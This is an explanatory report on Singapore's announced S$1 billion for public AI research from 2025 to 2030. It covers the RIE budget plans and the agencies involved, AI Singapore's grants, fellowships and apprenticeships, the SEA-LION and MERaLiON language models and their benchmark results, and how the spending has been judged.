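# Singapore's S$1 billion for public AI research, 2025 to 2030

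## What was announced, and how Singapore pays for research

On 24 January 2026, Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced at the Singapore AI Research Week gala dinner that the government would put more than S$1 billion into public research in artificial intelligence (AI) from 2025 to 2030. S$1 billion was then worth about US$779 million, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). The money comes under an updated National AI Research and Development Plan (NAIRD Plan). The plan has three parts, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026): fundamental research on AI itself, applied research that uses AI in particular fields, and the development of research talent from school pupils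 to professors. An earlier round of more than S$500 million covered 2019 to 2023, according to The Star's *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research* (2026).

The government gave two main reasons for the plan. Teo (2026), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, said that it rests on a belief that "excellence in R&D has intrinsic value and benefits society". The ministry also wants Singapore to be a hub for AI research where leading scientists and companies choose to work. These reasons can lead to different choices of project, and in practice Singapore's funders have leaned towards usefulness. Even in a call for fundamental research proposals, AI Singapore (2024), the national programme that awards AI research grants, asked for work that answers an important need "rather than solely curiosity-driven" work.

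### Public, fundamental and applied research

Public research here means work that the government pays for and that staff at universities and public research institutes carry out. Companies may take part, but they do not receive the grant. A subsidy that helps a shop or a shipping line adopt AI is a different kind of spending, with the quicker and narrower aim of raising that firm's productivity. Teo treated the two separately at the dinner, first thanking a fellow minister, Jeffrey Siow, for backing plans to speed up the use of AI in firms and the workforce, and then turning to the research plan.

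The line between research and adoption is less clear in the applied part of the plan, which is partly meant to get industry to use AI. Teo gave the example of Changi Airport, where she was speaking. The airport uses AI for baggage handling and security screening, and it developed new systems with a university and with A*STAR, the state agency that runs research institutes. Some of this work is research, and some is buying and running software.

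Fundamental AI research is work on the models and methods themselves, whatever their later use. For example, AI Singapore's 2022 call included the problem of removing a person's data from a trained model. A hospital might train a model on patients' records, and a patient might later ask it to remove every trace of their data, as European privacy law allows. Deleting the record from the database is easy, but the record may still influence the model. AI Singapore invited researchers to design algorithms that remove this influence, determine what guarantees the algorithms can offer, and find a way for outsiders to verify the removal. A good solution would also work for a bank or a social network.

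Applied AI research builds systems to solve problems in a particular field. The National Research Foundation's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 Report*, for example, describes SELENA+, a program that the National University of Singapore and the country's eye research centres trained to recognise eye disease in photographs of the retina. A national scheme screens between 120,000 and 200,000 people with diabetes every year at 23 clinics. SELENA+ assesses the photographs, human graders review the result, and most reports are ready within an hour. Under the next planned step, the program would decide on its own which patients need no referral, which is projected to halve the graders' workload. Such a system may add little new science, and its value depends on whether it works reliably in a clinic.

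### The five-year plans

The S$1 billion is part of a much larger and older system, in which Singapore budgets for research five years at a time. Each five-year Research, Innovation and Enterprise (RIE) plan sets out which fields take priority and how much the government intends to spend on research and on turning the results into products. The first plan, the National Technology Plan of 1991, aimed to build up a base of scientists and engineers. According to the National Research Foundation's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise (RIE)*, the government added "innovation and enterprise" in 2010, as it put more weight on commercial use. The totals below come from the foundation's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan*.

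| Plan | Years | Government budget |
|---|---|---|
| National Technology Plan 1995 | 1991–1995 | S$2 billion |
| Science & Technology Plan 2000 | 1996–2000 | S$4 billion |
| Science & Technology Plan 2005 | 2001–2005 | S$6 billion |
| Science & Technology Plan 2010 | 2006–2010 | S$13.5 billion |
| RIE2015 | 2011–2015 | S$16 billion |
| RIE2020 | 2016–2020 | S$19 billion |
| RIE2025 | 2021–2025 | S$28 billion |
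| RIE2030 | 2026–2030 | S$37 billion |

The steepest rise came with the plan that began in 2006, when the budget more than doubled. Since about then, the government has held research spending at roughly 1% of gross domestic product (GDP). Lee (2025), the former prime minister who now oversees research policy, put the period at nearly 20 years in his speech *SM Lee Hsien Loong at the Press Conference*. Research gets no larger a share of GDP than it did in 2010, so the later growth in the table mostly reflects a larger economy and higher prices. Singapore does offer researchers continuity. Lee promised stable investment "through thick and thin", and institutes, staff and unfinished projects carry over from each plan to the next.

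A sum that a minister announces under an RIE plan is an intention for several years. It can grow after the announcement, and it becomes spending only when particular programmes win approval. RIE2025 began at S$25 billion and received another S$3 billion in 2024. At the start, the government set aside about 15% of the budget as "White Space", a reserve for unforeseen needs, and it had used all of it by the end, some of it on AI. RIE2030 has a similar reserve of S$5 billion, plus S$1 billion for research facilities, and the National Research Foundation expects to commit the plan's S$37 billion in stages as programmes take shape.

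Singapore's budget year starts in April, so RIE2025 ended in March 2026 and RIE2030 began the next month. The period Teo named, 2025 to 2030, starts during RIE2025, although the National Research Foundation describes the S$1 billion as a commitment under RIE2030. The S$1 billion is a little under 3% of RIE2030's S$37 billion.

Within a plan, the government divides part of the money among four "domains", broad fields that ministries lead: manufacturing, trade and connectivity; health; cities and sustainability; and the Smart Nation and Digital Economy domain, which carries the NAIRD Plan. This last domain is the smallest. It started RIE2030 with S$1.2 billion, which also has to support quantum technology and cybersecurity. Another S$8.9 billion goes to core research across all subjects in the universities and A*STAR's institutes, S$7.5 billion goes to innovation and enterprise, and S$3.5 billion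 goes to talent.

Several of these budget lines fund AI research. The universities' line, for instance, funds a scheme that applies AI to the natural sciences, and the health line funds a medical AI model. The National Research Foundation estimates that about 7% of RIE2025, or some S$2 billion, went to work explicitly linked to AI. The NAIRD Plan is the centre of Singapore's public spending on AI research, but a good deal of that spending lies outside it.

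### Who does what

A council of ministers and leading figures from science and industry, chaired by Lee Hsien Loong, advises the government on research. It endorsed the current plan on 5 December 2025, according to the National Research Foundation's *Singapore unveils S$37 billion RIE2030 Plan to advance research and innovation* (2025).

The National Research Foundation (NRF) handles the daily work. It is a government department and has been part of the Prime Minister's Office since its founding on 1 January 2006. It drafts the strategy, administers the RIE plans, pays for programmes and runs some grant competitions itself. C2D3's *Restricted call*, a notice to researchers at the University of Cambridge, describes one of these competitions, an AI for Science call. Foreign scientists could join, but at least one of the two leaders had to work at a public institution of higher learning in Singapore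 or an A*STAR institute.

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) leads the Smart Nation and Digital Economy domain. It is responsible for Singapore's digital policy in general, so AI research is one of its many concerns. Teo called the NAIRD Plan a collaboration between the NRF and her ministry, and thanked the NRF's chairman, Heng Swee Keat, for his support.

AI Singapore, one level down, is a national programme that the NRF funds and the National University of Singapore hosts. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's founding announcement, *AI.SG* (2017), set out funding of up to S$150 million over five years and three jobs: to apply AI to large problems in society and industry, to build scientific depth, and to spread the use of AI among companies. Successive plans have funded it since then, and the Civil Service College's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore*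 names both RIE2020 and RIE2025 as sources. Because of its third job, AI Singapore supports adoption as well as research. It gives grants to professors and pays for doctoral students, and it has also built trial systems with firms. The rules that AI Singapore (2026) issued for its doctoral fellowships confirm that the arrangement was still in place in February 2026.

Two kinds of institution do the research. A*STAR, the Agency for Science, Technology and Research, dates from 2001 and runs public institutes with full-time scientists, many of whom work closely with industry. It mostly spends research money but also awards some. One example is its *Hong Kong–Singapore Joint Call for Proposals*, which requires Singaporean lead applicants to hold at least a 75% post at a "local publicly funded research institution".

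The other kind is the autonomous university, of which Singapore has six: the National University of Singapore (NUS), Nanyang Technological University (NTU), Singapore Management University, the Singapore University of Technology and Design, the Singapore Institute of Technology and the Singapore University of Social Sciences. They get much of their money from the state but manage their own affairs. NUS and NTU, the two largest in research, became corporations in 2006. A smaller group of eligible bodies is the research centres that foreign universities have opened at CREATE, a shared campus in Singapore.

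### From the budget to a laboratory

AI Singapore's call for fundamental research, announced on 5 December 2022, is an example of how money moves through this system. The NRF had already given AI Singapore money from the RIE budget. The call offered up to S$5 million per project for up to five years, with four permitted themes: false information, help for people who do several tasks at once, the removal of personal data from AI systems, and AI for science.

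To apply, a researcher needed a full-time post at one of the six universities, A*STAR or a CREATE centre, and a strong record of publication in AI. NUS, NTU and A*STAR could each submit up to five proposals, and the other institutions up to four each. Every proposal needed its institution's endorsement, so much of the competition took place within the institutions, before AI Singapore read any proposals. A scientific committee, an international panel and AI Singapore then judged the proposals on quality, novelty, feasibility, the team's record, the likely effect on the field and cost. People from start-ups and other companies could join a team as "collaborators", but AI Singapore ruled out any payment to them.

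A university or institute that wins a grant spends its own money first and claims it back every six months, with a schedule of expenses that its chief financial officer has certified. The grant can pay for new staff, equipment, materials, travel and scholarships, but not for buildings or people already on the payroll. The project's ceiling includes an allowance of 30% for indirect costs such as space, administration and support staff. Each April, the institution reports on the year's progress and the project's most important results.

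The 2022 projects could not start until 1 April 2024, almost sixteen months after the announcement, partly because AI Singapore had trouble convening its international panel. Later rounds were smaller and faster. The next call offered grants of up to S$1 million over three years, with seven months from announcement to start, according to AI Singapore's *AI Research Grant Call Application Portal is now closed* (2024). In April 2025, AI Singapore announced its *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025*, which paired computer scientists with scholars from the social sciences and humanities and offered up to S$1.2 million per project. It scheduled the start for 1 January 2026, three weeks before Teo's speech.

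These grants fund single projects. The AI research centres that Teo promised are standing teams for long-term questions, and setting one up also means finding people to lead it. Even a project grant can easily run past the end of the plan that funded it. A five-year project from the 2022 call, funded under RIE2025, can run until spring 2029, and the National Research Foundation confirms that laboratories will keep spending RIE2025 AI money during RIE2030.

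## 2017 to 2025: what earlier public money for AI research built

The National Research Foundation launched AI Singapore in May 2017 with up to S$150 million and a target of 100 AI projects and trial systems for real users, beginning in finance, healthcare and city management. The founding announcement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information also listed longer-term science, such as AI that can explain its decisions, and a series of "Grand Challenges" on large public problems. Ho Teck Hua, then a deputy president of the National University of Singapore, became executive chairman and stayed until June 2026.

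One of the challenges, in 2018, was on primary healthcare and led to JARVIS-DHL, a system that predicts what care patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol will need and adjusts their treatment. Initial studies found that its phone app improved patients' blood sugar control, according to the Civil Service College.

### Two strategies and the first S$500 million

Singapore's first National AI Strategy followed in 2019. In it the government chose five areas in which to promote the use of AI: transport and logistics, housing estates and city services, healthcare, education, and safety and security. It added finance and its own administration in November 2021. Research grants paid for only part of this work. MDDI's *Two New National AI Programmes Launched* (2021) described several services already in use. The eye-screening program SELENA+ was running in all 22 public polyclinics.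 Residents could report a broken street lamp to a chatbot on WhatsApp or Telegram, which would ask for details and pass the report to the right agency. A job-matching system had helped more than 2,000 people into work.

Sources differ on the first round of research money. The Star dated it to 2019 to 2023 and said that it came from both RIE2020 and RIE2025. In 2021, however, MDDI counted S$500 million for "AI-related activities" under RIE2020 alone and announced another S$180 million under RIE2025, which would make S$680 million. The two accounts may cover different years and activities, since RIE2020 began in 2016. The S$180 million was for fundamental research on obstacles to adoption, such as AI's need for large amounts of computing power and personal data; work to bring results into use in healthcare, finance and education; and joint projects between researchers and industry.

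In December 2023 the government replaced the strategy with version 2.0. The government promised to update the national plans for AI research so that Singapore would keep its lead in selected areas, turn more results into products and services, and build up talent and infrastructure for the long term. It also aimed to triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000 within five years.

The new research plan took another two years. In January 2025 Bernice Khoo of MDDI and Marvin Lee of the National Research Foundation, whose teams were drafting it, wrote in the Civil Service College's journal that fundamental research should give priority to responsible AI, resource-efficient AI and "reasoning AI". By the last they meant systems that can cope with unfamiliar situations and work alongside people. Meanwhile, the government had announced up to S$500 million for powerful computers, according to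 Smart Nation Singapore's *AI initiatives launched to uplift Singapore's economic potential* (2024). That sum is separate from the first round of research money, which was a similar amount.

### Grants, fellowships and apprentices

AI Singapore spends its money through a few schemes, of which the research grants are the most academic. AI Singapore intended the 2022 grants, its fifth call, for large collaborations. The sixth call, in 2024, kept only one of the four earlier themes, telling true information from false, and its smaller grants suit a single research group.

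Under AI Singapore's terms for the 2026 intake, its PhD fellowship covers full tuition fees for up to four years and a monthly allowance of up to S$6,700 for Singaporeans, S$6,500 for permanent residents and S$6,300 for other foreigners. Over four years, the allowance alone can come to about S$300,000. In return, each fellow must publish at least four papers as main author in journals or conferences from an approved list. A fellow with a paper at one of ten leading AI conferences can also receive up to S$8,000 for travel, which AI Singapore says is meant to keep Singapore visible and its research widely cited.

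After their degree, foreign fellows must work for two years at companies in Singapore, which can include the local offices of multinationals. The requirement lapses if they become citizens or permanent residents. The scheme therefore rewards academic publication during the degree but steers foreign graduates into industry rather than universities afterwards.

Two further schemes, 100 Experiments and the AI Apprenticeship Programme, work together. In 100 Experiments, a company brings a problem that it cannot solve with existing commercial software, and AI Singapore's engineers work with the company's staff to build a system for it. Apprentices do much of their training on these projects, supervised by full-time engineers. They may then stay with the company they built something for, or go elsewhere.

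The insurer Sompo joined 100 Experiments in 2019 to catch more fraudulent claims. Within seven months, the joint team had a machine-learning model that raised detection by 90%, and Sompo expected it to save S$200,000 to S$300,000 a year after three years. Another team built a model for IBM that sorts products by risk with over 90% accuracy, reducing a week of manual work to an hour. Both examples come from the Civil Service College's article. The projects were useful but modest; the expected saving at Sompo, for example, would pay for one or two engineers.

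By July 2026, AI Singapore had delivered over 300 AI projects and trained close to 500 Singaporean AI engineers, according to MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026). The project count is three times the original target, though it took nine years to reach. It does not show how many companies still use what they received, or how many would have built it anyway. The value of the engineers' training is easier to judge, because employers hired them. The programme had trained about 180 engineers by November 2021. It also reached many more people through short courses, including more than 5,000 working professionals in its first three years or so.

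### SEA-LION: building on other people's models

The best-known product of the earlier money is SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of large language models. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and can then answer questions, translate or summarise. AI Singapore has published SEA-LION since November 2023 as part of the National Multimodal LLM Programme. The case for it was that companies train such models mostly on English. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *SEA-LION* that popular open models did acceptably on tests derived from English but worse on tests written for Southeast Asia.

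A team with this aim can train a model from scratch. This gives the team control over everything, including the choice of texts, but it takes a lot of computing because the model has to learn grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming from nothing. Alternatively, the team can take a model whose developer has published its parameters, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned, and continue training it with regional text. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch. From version 2, it built on other developers' models, first Meta's Llama, then Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, the Swiss model Apertus and, most recently, NVIDIA's Nemotron.

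If an existing model is trained further on nothing but Thai and Indonesian for weeks, it gets worse at English and at programming, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For version 3, Ng and colleagues tested different mixtures in small trials before settling on 55% Southeast Asian text, 25% English and 20% computer code. The full run used 200 billion tokens, which are the words or fragments of words that a model processes. It took about six days on eight rented machines for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and ten days for a Gemma model with 9 billion.

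The team then trained the models to follow instructions, using 16.8 million question-and-answer pairs. Larger Gemma and Qwen models generated about 5 million of these in Southeast Asian languages, so a good part of the regional training material came from global models. Finally, the team combined the parameters of several versions of each model, partly to recover abilities that had weakened during training. On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test suite, the Gemma version scored 69.35, against 55.33 for Google's original. It also did better than the original in English.

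Version 4.8, released in September 2026, comes in two sizes, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each uses about a tenth of its parameters for any one token. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that the team trained the smaller model on 150 billion further tokens and the larger on 33.5 billion. Much of this data was reasoning problems, code, and passages in both a regional language and English, which were meant to help the model connect the two languages. *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) had already presented a cheaper way to build a Southeast Asian model, based on such parallel text.

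The team then used a Nemotron model with 550 billion parameters as a teacher. The smaller model wrote an answer, and the teacher indicated at each token what it would have been more likely to write. Training moved the smaller model towards those choices, and the process repeated. This has an advantage over copying the teacher's finished answers because it corrects mistakes the smaller model actually makes.

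#### The tokenizer problem

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list before the model processes it. The list reflects the texts its designers had available. A common English word is usually a single token, while a word in a script that was rare in those texts can break into many. The model then needs more steps to process the same sentence, learns less from each step, and can fit less text within its input limit.

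NVIDIA's tokenizer turns Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. AI Singapore set up version 4.8 to handle up to 128,000 tokens at once after its final training, but in Khmer that is only as much text as about 26,000 of the older tokens would hold. Training on more Khmer text does not fully solve the problem, because the tokenizer still splits the text into very small pieces.

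The team knew this but kept NVIDIA's tokenizer. Replacing its list of tokens would have meant changing the model's input and output layers, which hold much of what it has already learned. Earlier, for version 3, the team had been able to choose a better starting point. It picked Gemma partly for its vocabulary, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. Building on other people's models saves a programme a great deal of money, but it also means accepting decisions made with other languages in mind.

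#### What the tests found

SEA-HELM exists because translated tests can miss how people in the region write and what they know. The paper *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) divides the test suite into five parts: standard language tasks, abilities specific to large language models, regional linguistics, culture, and safety. Native speakers help to plan and write the tests, and the scoring adjusts for random guessing. The suite began with five languages, and AI Singapore has since added Malay and Burmese. The table compares the larger version 4.8 model with the Nemotron model it was built from, using scores that AI Singapore collected on 15 September 2026.

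| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 (120B) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 4.98 | 31.35 | 26.37 |
| Filipino | 66.92 | 71.01 | 4.09 |
| Indonesian | 70.78 | 73.10 | 2.32 |
| Malay | 68.66 | 73.25 | 4.59 |
| Tamil | 21.83 | 56.35 | 34.52 |
| Thai | 56.61 | 68.66 | 12.05 |
| Vietnamese | 55.31 | 70.36 | 15.05 |
| Average | 49.30 | 63.44 | 14.14 |

The large gains are in Tamil and Burmese, in which the original model was nearly useless. Performance in Indonesian, which the original already handled well, hardly changed. Filipino improved even though the first stage of further training included no Filipino text. AI Singapore attributes this to what the model learned from other languages and to general improvement, though the later instruction training did include Filipino.

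The smaller model gained less, with its average score rising from 46.89 to 51.57, and its Burmese score remained very poor at 10.61. On the safety tests, which check whether a model can recognise harmful or culturally offensive requests and replies, the larger model scored lower than before in Filipino and Indonesian, but its Tamil score rose from zero to 65.55.

These are AI Singapore's results for its own model on its own test. They may still be accurate, and the organisation publishes the leaderboard, but its team knows what is on the test better than anyone else.

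### MERaLiON: teaching a language model to listen

A*STAR built the other half of the programme, MERaLiON, a family of models that take in speech. It worked with a consortium of 17 companies, users and public agencies, including Microsoft, the bank OCBC and the ride-hailing company Grab. Speech systems trained mostly on American recordings struggle when speakers switch languages within a sentence, as people in Singapore often do, and with Singlish, the local form of English, which borrows words and grammar from Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

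A*STAR also built on existing parts. *MERaLiON-AudioLLM* (2024) describes the first model, which starts with Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. The team trained Whisper further on local recordings, including a government collection called the National Speech Corpus. Whisper's encoder turns sound into a series of vectors, lists of numbers that describe each moment of the recording. A language model cannot use these directly because it works on vectors that represent its own text tokens. The team therefore trained a small additional network, the adapter, to convert Whisper's vectors into ones the language model can use.

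The converted sound then goes into the language model with a written instruction, such as a request to summarise the recording in English, and the model writes its reply. A*STAR used SEA-LION version 3 as the language model, combining the two halves of the programme into one system.

A simpler design would transcribe the speech first and pass the text to a language model, but this would lose information that isn't in the words, such as an angry voice, a hesitation or a television in the background. An adapter can preserve some of this information. The newer MERaLiON2-Omni, which also processes images, gives the language model one audio token for every 300 milliseconds of sound, according to *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (2026). Half a minute of speech becomes about 100 tokens, which limits the computation needed while preserving some of the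 tone.

A*STAR has also trained its own speech encoder. *MERaLiON-SpeechEncoder* (2024) reports that the encoder recognised Singapore English and Singlish better than other leading models did. On a standard set of general speech tasks, it came slightly behind Microsoft's WavLM.

In *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), Liao, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at A*STAR, tested MERaLiON-2 and a range of other models on transcription and other speech tasks, using 597 hours of audio in 11 languages. The models included two commercial systems, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. All the models did poorly at translating speech, recognising emotion and finding the moment in a recording when someone mentions a given subject. Scores fell by as much as 41 percentage points when the written questions were in Burmese or Tamil instead of English. The weakness in recognising emotion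 matters particularly for MERaLiON, because the government says it understands emotional cues.

### Who uses the models, and what they cost

By May 2026 SEA-LION had over 60 deployments across the region, in healthcare, education, finance and government, according to the Singapore Government's update of its AI strategy. MERaLiON had been used in care for the elderly, protection against scam calls, and financial services. The largest known user of SEA-LION is GoTo, an Indonesian technology company, which built its own model, Sahabat-AI, on SEA-LION. GoTo uses Sahabat-AI across Gojek, its ride-hailing and delivery service, to understand Indonesian better.

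The government did not define "deployment", so the 60 could include both a service with millions of customers and a trial in a single clinic. Google DeepMind wrote that millions of people use the Gemma version, which is plausible if Gojek's customers count. In 2026, AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed about 2,900 recent downloads for one Qwen version, 1,300 for a larger one and fewer than 100 for a small Gemma version. These counts can understate use, since a company can download a model once and serve it to all its customers, but they do not suggest that many developers are trying it.

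Crypto News Navigator, a minor news site, put the cost of SEA-LION at S$70 million. That was the budget for the whole National Multimodal LLM Programme when the government announced it in December 2023, so the figure probably covers MERaLiON too. Very little of it went on computing for the final training runs. The further training of the two version 4.8 models took about 9,600 GPU-hours, which would cost well under US$100,000 at a few US dollars an hour. Most of the money must have gone on staff, data, tests, and the many earlier experiments and versions.

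### Do global models make SEA-LION unnecessary?

In 2023 American chatbots handled Thai and Burmese poorly. They have improved a great deal since then, which raises the question of whether Singapore still needs a model of its own. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It compares commercial models with open ones, including the 27-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION v4, on existing tests professionally translated into 12 Southeast Asian languages. The table gives average scores for the eight languages with the least training text, such as Khmer, Lao and Javanese.

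| Model | School mathematics | Science | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 96.4 | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 95.4 | 82.6 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 92.8 | 83.3 | 65.8 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 83.8 | 71.5 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 83.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost points in reading largely because it rephrased answers that the test required word for word. Otherwise the commercial models are well ahead, and Gemini is almost as good at mathematics in Lao or Khmer as in English.

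The last two rows are less favourable to AI Singapore. According to Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, SEA-LION v4 27B is Gemma 3 with further training on about 500 billion tokens. That training made almost no difference on these tests, and the SEA-LION model was slightly worse than the original at summarising. Version 4.8 improved far more over its base model, but that model had very little ability in Tamil or Burmese. It looks as if further training mainly helps where the base model is weak, and the best open models now have fewer weaknesses.

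This evidence is not conclusive. Han and colleagues worked at Google, which makes both Gemini and Gemma. Their tests are mostly translations of material from elsewhere, so they measure skills such as arithmetic in Javanese better than knowledge of how a Javanese family talks to its elders. The tests cover 12 languages, but not Tamil. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, the Gemma version of SEA-LION v4 ranked first for Tamil and Filipino on SEA-HELM, and fourth of 55 models overall.

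Mark Pereira, a member of AI Singapore's SEA-LION team, sees the model's role as the layer where language and culture matter most, perhaps as one of several models in a larger system, and as a way to give global models the regional nuance they lack. The developers do not claim to compete directly with those models, and Pereira said in GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that SEA-LION would not be "the one size that fits all solutions for everything". Users can adapt it freely, and a compact version runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital, for example, could use it without sending patients' records off-site.

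An open model that people can run on their own machines is valuable, but Gemma offers that too, and it now performs about as well as SEA-LION in most of these languages. The claim that SEA-LION has cultural knowledge is plausible, though the evidence comes mainly from AI Singapore's own tests. The strongest argument for the project may be its data and tests. AI Singapore has released over 1 trillion tokens of Southeast Asian text, according to its *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*, along with tests that any developer can run. If Google or Alibaba uses these to improve its own models, people in the region benefit without using SEA-LION, a benefit that deployment counts don't include.

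### How the government judged the spending

The government's own assessments have been favourable and fairly general. In 2021 it reported that the first strategy had made "good progress" and that pilots were on track to meet their milestones. In the May 2026 update it wrote that AI research in Singapore had "matured considerably", citing an international ranking, the uptake of the two language models, and the companies and researchers who had come to the country.

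In 2022 the government promised initiatives to train people in AI, with an additional US$50 million. In February 2026 He Ting Ru, a member of parliament for the opposition Workers' Party, asked whether the government judged that these initiatives had met their stated objectives, and on what basis.

According to MDDI's written answer (2026), the money went to expanding AI Singapore's apprenticeship programme and to a new fellowship for early-career researchers. The apprenticeship programme had trained over 400 people since 2018. Over 85% of them had taken jobs related to AI engineering elsewhere in the economy, and the rest had joined AI Singapore. The National Research Foundation had awarded four fellowships and would follow the fellows' progress, since their work had only just begun.

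The job figures suggest that employers valued the training. But the ministry did not say what the schemes' objectives had been, so it could not say whether they had been met. The headcount starts in 2018, four years before the money He was asking about. AI Singapore had trained about 180 of the 400 apprentices by November 2021, which leaves roughly 220 since then, and some of those would have trained without the expansion. The ministry gave no cost per apprentice and did not compare apprentices with similar graduates who never joined the programme. Many apprentices were already capable enough to win a competitive place, and some would surely have found AI jobs on their own.

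The exchange also did not cover the larger part of the spending. Both the question and the answer were about manpower, so Parliament heard nothing that day about what researchers had discovered with the grants or whether the language models had been worth their cost.

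## January 2026: what the S$1 billion consists of

In its press release of 24 January 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the money as an "additional investment" of "over S$1 billion" for "five years, from 2025 to 2030".

The funding is described as "over" S$1 billion, or "more than" in Teo's speech, so S$1 billion is the minimum and there is no stated maximum. Spending of S$1.02 billion or S$1.3 billion would fit. The government uses "up to" when it wants to set a maximum, as it did for AI Singapore's first S$150 million. The calculations below use exactly S$1 billion, so they are probably a little low.

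The S$1 billion is a share of the research budgets, and is "additional" only to what the government had already put into AI research. It did not increase the national research budget. The RIE2030 total was S$37 billion when Lee Hsien Loong announced it on 5 December 2025, seven weeks before Teo's speech, and it was still S$37 billion when the National Research Foundation published the full plan on 31 August 2026.

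The plan's dates are also imprecise. 2025 to 2030 covers six calendar years, so the "five years" must start partway through 2025. If they follow Singapore's budget years, they run from April 2025 to March 2030, and more than nine months had already passed when Teo announced the money. The plan would also start and end a year earlier than RIE2030, the budget that pays for most of it, which runs from April 2026 to March 2031.

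### Which budget pays

Straits Times reporter Lee Li Ying (2026) writes in *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* that the money comes from both RIE2025 and RIE2030, but the National Research Foundation describes the whole sum as a commitment under RIE2030.

The reporter's account fits the dates better, since RIE2030 could not pay for anything before April 2026. It also fits the small budget of the Smart Nation and Digital Economy domain, which includes the plan. If the full S$1 billion came from the domain's S$1.2 billion, only S$200 million would be left for five national quantum programmes, a leading quantum research centre and the national cybersecurity research programme. Some of the AI money very likely comes from RIE2025, other parts of RIE2030, or both.

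Some of the S$1 billion may be money that the government had already promised. AI for Science, a S$120 million programme to speed up scientific research with AI, dates from October 2024. In one passage of the full RIE2030 plan, the foundation lists the use of AI in science as one of the NAIRD Plan's three main strands. In another, it lists the strands as fundamental research, applied research and talent, and does not mention AI for Science. If the programme does count towards the S$1 billion, as much as 12% of the total was public knowledge more than a year before the gala dinner.

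The table shows how the foundation divided RIE2030 at the start, with examples of AI work under each heading.

| Part of RIE2030 | Amount | Examples of AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Health | S$4.7 billion | A medical AI model; drug discovery |
| Manufacturing, trade and connectivity | S$2.9 billion | Robots that learn; automation at the port and airport |
| Cities and sustainability | S$2.0 billion | An AI centre for the building industry; weather prediction |
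| Smart Nation and Digital Economy | S$1.2 billion | The NAIRD Plan; security of AI systems |
| Core research in universities and A*STAR | S$8.9 billion | AI for Science |
| Innovation and enterprise | S$7.5 billion | No separate AI programme |
| Talent | S$3.5 billion | Fellowships open to AI researchers among others |
| Reserve and research facilities | S$6.0 billion | Not yet allocated |

The first four rows are the domains, which total S$10.8 billion. About S$2.75 billion of that goes to four large new programmes on semiconductors, transport, healthy ageing and decarbonisation. The rows add up to S$36.7 billion because of rounding. All the amounts can change during the five years. The foundation says it will allocate more as needed for the National AI Missions, a government drive to bring AI into manufacturing, transport links, finance and healthcare.

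In the first announcement of RIE2030, in December 2025, the National Research Foundation gave AI one general sentence, shared with data and computing, and named no sum for it. On 12 February 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong presented the S$37 billion again in his Budget speech, this time as part of an economic strategy that stressed semiconductors, quantum technology and decarbonisation, according to The Online Citizen's *Budget 2026* (2026). Because this was the same S$37 billion, anyone adding up that winter's research announcements could easily count the AI money three times.

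### How much it comes to

Spread evenly over five years, S$1 billion is S$200 million a year. The first round was just over S$500 million from 2019 to 2023, or about S$100 million a year. On these figures, the government has roughly doubled its yearly spending on the programme.

Whether the annual rate of funding doubled depends on which account of the first round is right. If all of the S$680 million that MDDI counted in 2021 was for 2019 to 2023, the earlier rate was S$136 million a year and the new one is only about one and a half times as high. If some of it was spent before 2019, the earlier rate was lower and the increase is larger. It is also unclear whether either total includes the US$50 million for training that the government announced in 2022. None of these figures are adjusted for inflation, so the real increase is smaller.

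The increase is still faster than that of the overall research budget, which rose by 32% between RIE2025 and RIE2030. The announced S$1 billion is at most 2.7% of RIE2030. If the five years began in April 2025 and spending is even, S$200 million falls under RIE2025, and the remaining S$800 million is about 2.2% of RIE2030.

AI research gets 2% or 3% of the plan's money, about as much as the government's other main priorities, and few single items are larger. The semiconductor, transport and decarbonisation programmes have S$800 million each and the one on healthy ageing has S$350 million, according to BritCham Singapore's *New $300m grant to fund nascent technologies in Singapore under RIE2030*. A government scheme that invests in start-ups will get another S$1 billion.

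S$1 billion is a large sum for the laboratories. It would pay for 200 projects at S$5 million each, the maximum in AI Singapore's 2022 call for fundamental research. But much of the money will go to other things, including scholarships, engineers and the new research centres.

The National Research Foundation linked 7% of RIE2025 to AI, which comes to almost S$400 million a year, about twice what the new plan provides. The same share of RIE2030 would be S$2.6 billion. The foundation has not published the list of projects behind its estimate, and "linked to AI" could cover a hospital study that uses AI as one tool among several. Even so, doubling the money under the NAIRD Plan does not mean that the country's AI research has doubled.

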